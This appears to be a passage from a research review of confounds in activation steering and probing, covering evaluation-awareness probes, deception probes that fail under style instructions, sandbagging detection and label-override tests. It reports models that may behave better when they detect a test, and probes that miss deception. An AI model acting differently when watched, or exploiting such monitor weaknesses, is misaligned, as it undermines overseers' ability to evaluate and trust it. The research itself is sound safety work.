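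Prompts that share a template can still differ in more than one way. Removing "2006" from a question about a film makes the question both ambiguous and shorter. Kimi K3 also always edited the same side of the pair, writing the ambiguous questions, the questions about fictional things and the harmless requests. Any traces of its editing therefore coincide with the label in both the fitting pairs and the test pairs. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) acknowledges that its own pairs may also differ in more than the single intended concept.

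There is some evidence that editing traces don't dominate. The edited prompts call for abstention in the fictional pairs but for an answer in the harmful pairs, so editing traces would make those two directions less similar. Yet at the layers where they steered best, the two directions had a cosine of 0.19, the highest of the three pairings. Subtracting the harmfulness direction also made the model invent an actress for a film character it had previously said it didn't recall. Both results are easier to explain if the directions share a component for abstention itself.

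### What each remedy needs and leaves in place

The remedies differ mainly in how much a researcher must know about the confound in advance.

| Remedy | What the researcher needs | What can stay in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A way to change the behaviour and keep the rest of the text | Anything that changes along with the behaviour, such as length |
| Balancing | A label for the confound on every example, and examples of every combination | Confounds that nobody labelled |
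| Deleting a known direction | A good estimate of the confound's direction | Other confounds, and any part of this one that the estimate misses |
| Projection against other classes | Examples of several other behaviours | Confounds found only in the target's examples |
| Pooling several templates | Templates that bring in different confounds | Confounds common to all the templates |

Matched pairs require the least knowledge of particular confounds, because whatever the two texts share cancels out. But they are hard to make. In the abstention study, checks by rules and by a language model rejected nearly a quarter of the pairs, leaving 767 of 1,000 fictional pairs and 377 of 500 harmful ones.

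Some datasets already contain several answers to each question. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses these answers to compute a difference within each question, then averages the differences over questions. Every question gets equal weight, so a few questions with many answers can't dominate the average.

When no pairs exist, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* matches each positive activation with the most similar negative one. This is a reasonable way to cancel shared content, but it doesn't separate wanted differences from unwanted ones. Because it selects the negative that is closest overall, it may also reduce the behaviour difference. If all the positive examples have a layout that the negatives lack, no match can cancel that layout.

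Balancing works well for visible features such as answer letters, but it is harder when a confound comes from the model's own performance. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes directions built by contrasting cases a model gets right with cases it gets wrong when judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors are concentrated in one class, the direction captures a preference for a label rather than better reasoning. The paper's suggested fix is to balance the right and wrong cases within each class. Extracting the direction with principal component analysis instead of a difference in means didn't solve the problem, as expected, since the confound is in the data.

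Deletion can do more harm than balancing when the confound and the behaviour overlap. If $u$ is the confound's direction, with length 1, deletion gives

$$v' = v - (u^\top v)\,u$$

Deleting $u$ removes everything along it, including the part that belongs to the behaviour. For instance, if a model's refusals are usually formal, deleting formality may weaken a refusal direction, even if formality entered the fitting data by accident. If the behaviour component $b$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with $u$, deletion leaves 0.8 of its length, and at a cosine of 0.9 it leaves only 0.44. Balancing the data would have kept all of $b$.

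Deleting a confound may remove less of the direction when the confound is an answer letter. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of a direction to which the answer letters' scores were most sensitive. This part made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3% of the push towards the letters used in fitting. Removing it would leave most of the direction, but the remainder wouldn't necessarily steer towards the intended meaning.

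*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* suggests another version, which removes from the steering vector the directions that the model's output step uses to score the labels. This removes only the vector's direct effect on the label scores. Later layers could still turn the rest of the vector into a preference for a label.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses explanations of what sparse autoencoder features represent to identify the spurious ones, then subtracts a weighted vector of these from the difference in means. It therefore doesn't need a single confound direction. The result depends on the weight and on whether the explanations are right. If a direction contains $2.4t$ from a template and the researcher subtracts $3t$, the remaining $-0.6t$ pushes away from the template.

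Pooling templates is the easiest remedy when the researcher doesn't know what the confounds are. Suppose each of $m$ templates gives a direction $b + 2.4t_i$, where $b$ and the $t_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as in the earlier worked example. Averaging the $m$ directions keeps all of $b$ and shrinks the confound part to length $2.4/\sqrt{m}$. Four templates reduce that length to 1.2 and raise the cosine with $b$ from 0.385 to 0.64. Sixteen templates reduce it to 0.6 and raise the cosine to 0.86.

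These figures hold if the templates' confounds are unrelated. But if the positive answers are longer than the negative ones in all sixteen templates, the length component doesn't shrink.

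## Classifier experiments that separate format, style and context

A confound present in every template, like the longer positive answers, is hard to find by steering alone, but a probe can help. The researcher trains the probe on the same data as the steering direction, then tests it on prompts that have the suspected confound without the behaviour, or the behaviour without the confound. If the probe's predictions track the confound, the fitting data are unbalanced, and a difference in means computed from them contains the same imbalance. The researcher still has to measure the effect of steering with that direction separately.

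### What a probe can reveal about steering

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared reading with steering on a single task. They gave models conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 (chance is 0.5).

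A second classifier, given no activations but only the conflict involved, the styles of the two instructions and which side made which demand, scored 0.80. Identifying the conflict is enough to get most of that score, because some conflicts nearly always go the same way. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points to the score from these labels alone.

The direction with the best separation at layer 12 was almost useless for steering. On four of the conflicts, it raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt only from 0.132 to 0.156. The average of four logistic-regression probes, each fitted on one conflict, raised that share to 0.530. At a lower strength, the average reached 0.395, while none of the four probes exceeded 0.26 alone. We would expect this if the probes shared one component and had different confounds, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.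 The test also used the same four conflicts as the fitting data, so the result is weak evidence about new conflicts.

The best-separating direction was

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of the difference in means along which examples of the same class already vary a lot. The result can point somewhere quite different. Averaged over layers, its absolute cosine with the difference in means was 0.022, and that between logistic regression and the difference in means was 0.069. A failed probe is thus better evidence about the data than about the particular vector a researcher would add.

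### Devbunova's two-by-two design

Much of the work on format confounds concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave better during safety tests than it does afterwards. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, but these differ in layout as well as in context.

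Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by building prompts for all four combinations.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue | Opening requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

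Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, first sorted the requests by type. Devbunova used only those that could sensibly become multiple-choice or structured word problems, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them. Its instructions were to keep the original task and not to mention an evaluation.

The standard probe was trained on only two of the four cells, benchmark tests and casual requests. The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so Devbunova matched the lengths of these prompts, which left 1,076 in each of the two cells. A second, "paired" probe was trained on all four cells. Both probes used the last token's activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

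| Probe | Benchmark tests | Casual tests | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions followed the layout almost perfectly. Its error on rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers with detailed results, so an unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain the high error.

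Devbunova also had casual requests rewritten in an academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe still classified almost none of them as tests. When requests in benchmark format were given the same tone, the probe classified 88–91% of them as tests, slightly fewer than without the academic tone. Formality therefore can't account for the 94.5%.

Leftover answers in the rewritten prompts mattered more. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer field, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. The leftover answers had hidden part of the format effect.

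The 94.5% result is more convincing than the 0.0% on casual tests. The casual tests are opening lines from MuTual, which Devbunova describes as an approximation. Without the rest of the exercise, such a line may contain nothing that marks it as a test, so classifying it as ordinary conversation could be reasonable.

A milder problem with the rewritten requests is that their labels record where they came from, but the model sees only the text. A person shown a question with four lettered options might also take it for a test. The experiment shows that the probe doesn't track a prompt's origin once its layout changes, but it doesn't show whether the model treats the layout as a sign that someone is testing it.

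### What the paired probe may have learned

Format alone can't produce the paired probe's accuracy. Suppose a detector gives every benchmark-format prompt a score of 1 and every casual prompt a score of 0. If $p_T$ is the share of tests in benchmark format and $p_U$ is the share for ordinary use, and ties count as half, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_T - p_U}{2}$$

In the standard contrast, $p_T$ is 1 and $p_U$ is 0, so a detector that uses only layout scores 1. If each format is as common in tests as in ordinary use, that detector scores 0.5. The paired probe must therefore have used something besides layout.

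The probe could be detecting the source of each prompt. All the casual tests came from MuTual and all the casual requests from ShareGPT. In benchmark format, the tests were original questions and the requests were DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. A probe that detected MuTual's dialogue and DeepSeek-V3's wording could sort all four groups into tests and requests without representing evaluation. The slot-flipped pairs had a similar weakness, since a language model wrote only one side of each.

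Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random 20% of the same pools, so every source appeared in both training and test data. This shows that the probe works on new prompts from known sources. Checking whether it detects tests in general would require leaving a whole source out of training, for example by training with MuTual and testing on casual test questions from elsewhere.

Results on safety benchmarks are some evidence that the probes don't detect tests in general. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests for testing models, and neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from them as a test. These prompts are mostly plain requests, so they may not look like tests. But Devbunova notes that earlier probes by Nguyen and colleagues consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests, which suggests that the choice of training data strongly affects what an "evaluation" probe detects.

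### Repeating the test on more models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts on 32 model runs. As well as testing probes, they asked each model to tell tests from ordinary use. On ordinary transcripts, Gemma 2 9B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 0.644. These fell to 0.508 and 0.491 when format and context varied separately. Both models did well on tests in benchmark format but mistook nearly all ordinary requests in that format for tests.

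The best score on the crossed prompts was 0.622, and some were well below 0.5, such as 0.329 for Phi-4-mini. Unequal cell sizes may partly explain the scores below 0.5. By the formula above, a classifier that detects only format would score 0.4 if 40% of the tests and 60% of the ordinary prompts were in benchmark format.

For ten Gemma models, Nayan and colleagues also fitted difference-in-means probes on a separate set of contrasting prompts and tested them on Devbunova's. Each model's best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. Choosing the best of up to 47 layers on the test data inflates the higher figures, so the results are weak evidence for a direction that works across formats.

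One feature of a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 1B provides some support for the worry about sources. Its average activation was 12.3 on original benchmark questions, 1.7 on the rewritten requests and 0.04 on MuTual lines. A paired probe could use such a feature to separate benchmark questions from rewrites, even though the two kinds of test don't share it.

Nayan and colleagues argue that a format-independent signal nevertheless exists. They trained a logistic probe on questions about whether a model was under developer oversight, then rewrote held-out questions in ways that lowered Gemma 2 9B Instruct's own accuracy from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. The probe's AUROC on the rewritten questions stayed at 0.983 or higher.

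But one of these rewrites only added a fixed request for JSON output to every question, and the other two only added fixed text saying that the assistant was being tested. None swapped the formats of tests and ordinary prompts, so any cue that separated the original questions was still there. The probe still worked, which shows that its signal withstands additions to the prompt, but not that it is independent of format.

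A difference-in-means probe stayed near chance on the same rewrites. This matters for steering because difference in means is the usual way to build a steering direction. Nayan and colleagues steered models with a contrastive direction and compared it with random ones, but the logistic probe's score is weak evidence of how that direction would perform.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found a similar problem with contrastive directions when predicting whether a specially trained model would emit a marker. One direction scored 0.931 on BBH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, and would have looked excellent if tested only there, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485. The contrastive directions all had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

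### Whether scale weakens the format explanation

Larger models might rely less on layout. According to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Chaudhary and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. If the probes used to measure such a trend respond to layout, the trend may partly reflect how clearly models of different sizes represent layout.

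In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to explain why a prompt looked like a test or ordinary use. Llama 3.3 70B sorted the explanations into categories and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. The rows don't add up to 100% because some explanations fit none of these categories.

| Model | Layout | Artificial content | Inferring the purpose or recognising a benchmark |
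|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5% | 51.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Layout and artificial content together fall from at least 90% in the three smallest models to 60–66% in the two largest. Most of the fall comes from artificial content, such as invented variable names. Layout alone falls by about ten points in both the Gemma and Phi families. Recognising a benchmark is also an odd kind of context, because a model can do it from memorised text.

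Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the explanations may not describe what caused the classification, so they also used integrated gradients, which gives each input token a share of the model's output score. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. So the larger model doesn't depend entirely on a few formatting marks. But a legal or academic tone is also spread over a whole text, so a signal spread over many tokens isn't necessarily a response to context.

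In a more direct test of surface cues, a language model rewrote test prompts as workplace requests. This changed the classification from test to ordinary use on 46.5% of prompts for Gemma 3 1B, 56.0% for the 4B version and 40.5% for the 12B version. The 12B model was only a little more resistant. The edits also replaced artificial names and added a realistic setting, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from layout.

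The steering direction in this study also has a format problem, because Singh and Chaudhary fitted it on questions such as whether the model knows it is undergoing a benchmark test, with "Yes" and "No" as lettered options. On a different dataset, its AUROC in Phi-3 Medium ranged from 0.22 to 0.73 depending on the layer. At 0.22, the direction mostly ranked tests below ordinary prompts. Singh and Chaudhary plot signal strength as the distance from 0.5, which hides this reversal.

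The format explanation is somewhat weaker for the reasons that larger models give, but not yet for probes. In Nayan and colleagues' study, the AUROC on ordinary transcripts rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, whereas instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. On the crossed prompts, a model with 1 billion parameters scored highest.

These results cover fairly small open models and shouldn't be extended to the strongest systems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The model could clearly comment on being tested, regardless of what a probe on its activations would have detected. Determining how much this behaviour depends on format would require running crossed prompts on models of that size.

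### Deception probes under a change of style

Layout was the main confound in the evaluation studies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used the same questions and layout for both classes. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to be honest and once with one to give false answers. A logistic probe applied to the last token of each answer separated the two sets with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

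Kumar then added a style instruction, such as to answer like a pirate or in formal academic language, to both system prompts. For each of eight styles, the models produced 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC without a style instruction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Average over eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Layer read | 8 of 26 | 33 of 34 | 23 of 48 | 27 of 62 |

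On the 27B model, every style brought the probe close to chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully. But the comparison between sizes is weak because the probes read from very different depths, ranging from 31% of the way through the 1B model to 97% of the way through the 4B one.

Classifiers trained on varied styles scored well on styles they had not seen. Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the clean training data and tested on the other four styles. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The 27B experiment also used a new layer, which accounts for most of its apparent recovery.

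| Probe on the 27B model | Layer | Average on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only, original test | 27 | 0.485 |
| Clean text only, new layer | 34 | 0.921 |
| Clean text plus four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

At the same layer, style-varied training added 0.062, a useful gain, particularly for sarcasm, where the score rose from 0.793 to 0.932. But this gain doesn't support Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data entirely explain the collapse, since a probe trained on equally narrow data did well a few layers later. Testing on clean data wouldn't have revealed the better layer, because every layer beyond the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996 on it.

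Even the repaired probe may not detect deception. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly false answers still contained the correct answer, and the original probes detected these about as well as the successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 on the 27B model. The probes apparently detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it succeeds. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so simple differences in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the probes' scores.

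Probes also failed to transfer between datasets. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs, so it ranked most of them the wrong way round. Retraining probes at the layer best suited to the new dataset didn't improve transfer on average.

Kumar also found that a probe using only the direction along which the activations varied most scored between 0.61 and 0.80, and that exceeding 0.90 on all four models took five such directions. Kumar takes this to rule out a single deception direction, but a full logistic probe also projects the activations onto one direction, and it scored nearly 1. The result shows that the direction of greatest variation isn't the one that separates the classes. The transfer failures are better evidence against a single direction for all deception.

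### Why style mattered here and hardly mattered for Devbunova

Formal academic language left Devbunova's probe almost unchanged but reduced Kumar's 27B probe to 0.482. Part of this difference comes from the data used to fit the probes. In Devbunova's standard contrast, layout separated the classes almost perfectly, so tone added little to the classification. In Kumar's data, both classes had the same layout and differed only in ways caused by the system prompts, which could include tone and phrasing.

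Devbunova applied probes at the end of a rewritten prompt, whereas Kumar applied them at the end of an answer that the model had written in the new style. A style instruction can change every token in that answer.

The two measures also respond differently to a change of style. Devbunova counted how many prompts crossed a threshold. If a formal tone raised the prompts' scores from −10 to −4 and the threshold was 0, the count would stay at zero. The near-zero result therefore shows that tone alone doesn't make the probe classify a request as a test, but the probe's score may still depend on tone.

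AUROC, by contrast, depends only on how the scores rank, so it wouldn't change if pirate language added the same amount to every score. A fall to chance means that the style either changed the difference between honest and deceptive activations or added enough scatter to hide it. A fixed style component, as in the additive formula, can't explain the fall, so subtracting one from the direction wouldn't reverse it.

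### Selecting components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to make deception probes generalise better by restricting which parts of the activations the probes could use. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios that gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct an opportunity to lie, then tested them on three other datasets: reports about insider trading, later denials of it, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

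Yoo and Skapars split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They searched the first 100, repeatedly adding the component that most improved performance on the target dataset. They trained the probe's weights only on the role-playing data but used target labels to choose the components. They then tested the result on target examples held out from the search.

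| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search needed an average of 15 components for the reports, 14 for sandbagging and eight for the denials, where the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and left little room for improvement. Using the same number of highest-variance components gave much worse results on the two harder datasets, so having fewer dimensions doesn't explain the gain. The components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

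The figures obtained with target labels are an upper limit, because someone facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have those labels. The selected components also varied with the target. Only five appeared in more than one of the three lists, and the two insider-trading lists shared none. Different components may carry overlapping information, but the selection looks more like a separate set for each target than one general deception subspace.

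Selecting components with a language model is more realistic. GPT-5-mini read the role-playing examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components rated highest in two runs. This selection closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the upper limit on the reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. One selected component contrasted denials or innocent explanations with specific, incriminating details. GPT-5-mini gave a low rating to a component that contrasted language about medical leave with language about projects.

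Yoo and Skapars did not add or remove any of these components while the model was running. To test whether the components are useful for steering, a researcher could project a difference-in-means vector onto the 19 components and compare the effects of the projected and original vectors on new deception tasks.

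## Tests on the steered model: solved tasks, swapped labels and control directions

A vector that steers the model successfully on its target task may just be pushing it towards one answer. Researchers can test for this by steering on tasks the model already solves, where such a push would lower accuracy, by swapping the meanings of the answer labels, or by comparing the vector with control vectors added in the same way.

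### A vector that seemed to repair reasoning

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos gave models a premise and a hypothesis and asked them to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise or "contradiction" if it conflicts with it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob".

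Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered "entailment" to almost every question. It scored 99.7% and 100% on two rules where that is always the right answer, and 0% on two rules where the right answer is always "contradiction". Its overall accuracy was still about 70%, because "entailment" was the right answer to about 70% of the questions.

To repair this, Yuan and Vlachos took the model's average activations on 100 contradictions that it got right and subtracted the average on 100 that it got wrong. The successes came from prompts with worked examples. Both sets contain only contradictions, so they look well matched. But the model had written "contradiction" in every success and "entailment" in every failure. If $r$ is the component for recognising a contradiction and $\ell$ is the difference between having written one label and the other, the vector is

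$$v = r + \ell$$

Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. The label differs between the two sets in every example, so the data can't separate $\ell$ from $r$, and the vector may contain no $r$. If the failures came from prompts without worked examples, the vector also contains a component for the absence of worked examples.

They added the vector at layer 13 of 16, but only on the two failing rules. Accuracy on those rules rose to 100%, and the other rules were unaffected because the vector was never added there. Every question under the failing rules has the answer "contradiction", so choosing which rules to steer amounts to supplying the answer, and a program that printed "contradiction" for those rules would also have scored 100%.

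### The Cross-Rule Transfer test

Yuan and Vlachos therefore propose a test called Cross-Rule Transfer, which applies the vector to questions that the model already answers correctly. It has four steps:

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate and which use the same answer labels as the failing rules.
2. Add the vector on every question from those rules.
3. Measure accuracy again and count how many errors use the label that the vector was meant to produce. McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right, checks that the change isn't chance.
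4. If accuracy stays at 95% or higher, classify the vector as a repair. If accuracy falls and most errors use the target label, classify it as a label override.

On 500 questions from the two solved rules, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were false "contradiction" answers. The result varied by less than one percentage point across five random samples. The problem also occurs outside Yuan and Vlachos's own templates. A vector they fitted on errors from MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on questions the model could already answer.

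To reveal a push towards one label, the solved rules must use the same labels as the failing ones, and their correct answer must be the other label. A push towards "contradiction" would do little visible damage on unrelated tasks such as trivia, where researchers often look for side effects, because the model is unlikely to write that word there anyway. It would also do no harm on contradictions that the model already recognised.

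Yuan and Vlachos report a second result, for Qwen 3.5 9B, but it is only indicative. The unsteered model got 45.2% of the entailment questions right, below the 95% the test requires. Steering raised this to 74.2% and cut false contradictions from 270 to 129. They explain that Qwen's vector points towards "entailment", which would produce this gain without any improvement in reasoning. Better reasoning could produce it too, and we can't tell which it was from a model that starts with so many errors. It is also hard to see how a vector pointing towards "entailment" could have given Qwen the 100% they report on contradictions, unless they reversed its sign there.

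### Could the steering have been too strong?

A vector that helps at a moderate strength can be harmful at a higher one. Yuan and Vlachos scaled Llama's vector to length 1 and used a strength of 1.5. They also tried other strengths, without restricting the vector to the failing rules. The second column is for the original data and the third is for CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relations.

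| Strength | Original data | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 68.3% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 68.3% | 50% |

These figures don't match how the paper describes them. The main text says that strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to fix the contradictions and that no strength fixes them without ruining the solved rules, but the table has perfect scores from 0.25 upwards. An appendix describes those scores as recovery on contradictions, but the unsteered model's 69.6% must come from the mixed data, because that model got no contradictions right.

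If every row refers to the mixed data, the model steered at strengths of 0.25 to 1.0 answered everything correctly, including the solved rules, and the fall to 40.4% came from steering too strongly. If the perfect scores refer only to contradictions, we don't know how the model did on the solved rules at those strengths. The sweep therefore doesn't rule out excessive strength as the cause of the fall. Separate scores for the solved rules at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 would show whether it was.

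Even a perfect score on both kinds of rule wouldn't show that steering had repaired the model. Suppose the correct answer is "contradiction" on the failing rules and "entailment" on the solved ones, and the margin, the logit of "entailment" minus the logit of "contradiction", is 1 on the failing rules and 6 on the solved ones. A constant push of 3 towards "contradiction" changes the margins to −2 and 3, so the model gets every question right and passes Cross-Rule Transfer. A push of 7 changes them to −6 and −1, so the model gets the solved rules wrong. Both pushes only make the model favour one label. A failure on the solved rules is therefore more informative than a pass, although at high strength even a failure is ambiguous.

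The change in the margin would be more informative than accuracy, because a pure label push changes the margin by about the same amount on both kinds of rule at any strength, while a repair should change it much more on the contradictions.

Yuan and Vlachos also changed where they added the vector, and the results are better evidence for a label push. Llama wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only while it wrote the label fixed all of the contradictions, and steering only during the reasoning fixed none. The same vector is added for every question, so it can't carry the answer to a particular one. It could improve the model's reasoning only by changing how the model processes the question, but adding it during the reasoning, when that processing should matter most, had no effect on the outcome. This result and the way the vector was built make a label push very likely,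 although the steering strength may partly explain the 40.4% figure.

### Adding a constant to the label's logit

A simpler way to push a model towards a label is to add a constant to that label's logit without changing the activations. If a steering vector does no better than this, there is little reason to think that it changes the model's reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos chose a constant of 3 to match the change in logits that the vector caused. Adding 3 multiplies the odds of the label by about 20.

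The model uses an output vector for each label to turn its final activations into that label's logit. If $v$ is parallel to the difference between the two labels' output vectors, adding $\alpha v$ near the end of the network changes the difference between their logits by roughly a constant, so the two methods should be close to equivalent. Yuan and Vlachos compare the results of the two methods and leave a direct measurement of this alignment to future work. The table gives Llama's accuracy on three other reasoning tasks, with 100 questions each.

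| Task | Unsteered | Steered | Constant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA (positions of objects) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 54% | 46% | 46% |

The unsteered model answered "entailment" to every question, and the model steered with either method answered "contradiction" to every question, so each pair of accuracies adds up to 100%. The exact agreement between the methods is also less impressive, because any two methods that force the same label on every question will have identical scores. A better comparison would use steering strengths at which only some answers change, and check whether both methods change the same ones. The paper also describes these sets as evenly balanced, but a model that always answers "entailment" can't score 71% on a balanced set.

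On CLUTRR, the model scores 50% both with and without steering, although steering changes every answer. Counting how often the model gives each label avoids the mistake of concluding from accuracy alone that the vector did nothing.

Accuracy can be misleading for a different reason with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B. Steering raised its scores on the three tasks from 0–6% to 94–100%. Almost none of its unsteered answers contained a label in the expected format, and Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector only forced the model to use that format. This explains the low initial scores but not the near-perfect steered ones. The steered answers included both labels on two of the tasks, and a single forced label can't be right for every example in a mixed set. Either DeepSeek could already do the tasks but failed to write usable answers, or something was wrong with the scoring. In either case,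 the higher scores would not mean that the vector improved the model's reasoning.

Yuan and Vlachos also translated Llama's vector into Qwen's activation space with a fitted linear map. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, which they attribute to the models representing labels in similar ways. But a shared representation of contradiction would also transfer, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

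### What a change in the computation looks like

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with a task where they could distinguish a change in the model's computation from a push towards an answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a series of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 that depends on the order of the moves.

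The researchers changed the activations at the token where the model had just written this bit, so that they represented the opposite value, and left the written text alone. If the model works from its activations, its next state should follow from applying the next move to the changed value. This happened on 80% of test items under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's result changed to fit the new move, which wouldn't happen if the edit were a fixed push towards one answer.

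They then built a function vector for the first version of the task. It produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out examples, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that contained the direct edit.

### Swapping the labels

Most behaviours have no known rule like this for what should happen next, but researchers can still change what the labels mean. A label-swap test keeps the question and the vector the same but changes which label the prompt assigns to the correct answer. A vector that favours the correct answer should make whichever label is correct more likely, while one that favours a particular label should make that label more likely both before and after the swap.

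Shih and colleagues did this with function vectors for word tasks such as translation, using two arbitrary labels. Let $g_0$ be the change that steering causes in the logit of label 0 minus the logit of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and let $g_1$ be the same change when label 1 is correct. They split the effect into two parts:

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ is the part that follows the correct answer, and $T$ is the part that stays with the same label. A vector that added 1 to the margin of whichever answer was correct would have $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = -1$, giving $S = 1$ and $T = 0$. A constant push of 1 towards label 0 would give $S = 0$ and $T = 1$. The last two rows of the table follow from $S$ and $T$.

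| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered answers that follow the assigned labels | 93.3% | 70.3% |
| $S$, follows the correct answer | −0.315 | −0.250 |
| $T$, stays with the label | −1.094 | 0.225 |
| Change when label 0 is correct ($g_0$) | −1.41 | −0.03 |
| Change when label 1 is correct ($g_1$) | −0.78 | 0.48 |

Without steering, both models mostly followed the new assignment, but the steering effect didn't reverse with it. On Qwen, the vectors pushed towards label 1 whichever label was correct. On Llama, they had almost no effect when label 0 was correct, and pushed towards label 0 when it was wrong. $S$ is negative for both models, so on average steering moved them slightly away from the correct answer. Llama followed the assignment less reliably than Qwen, but that doesn't explain the negative $S$, because $S$ became more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only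 the questions that a model solved under both assignments.

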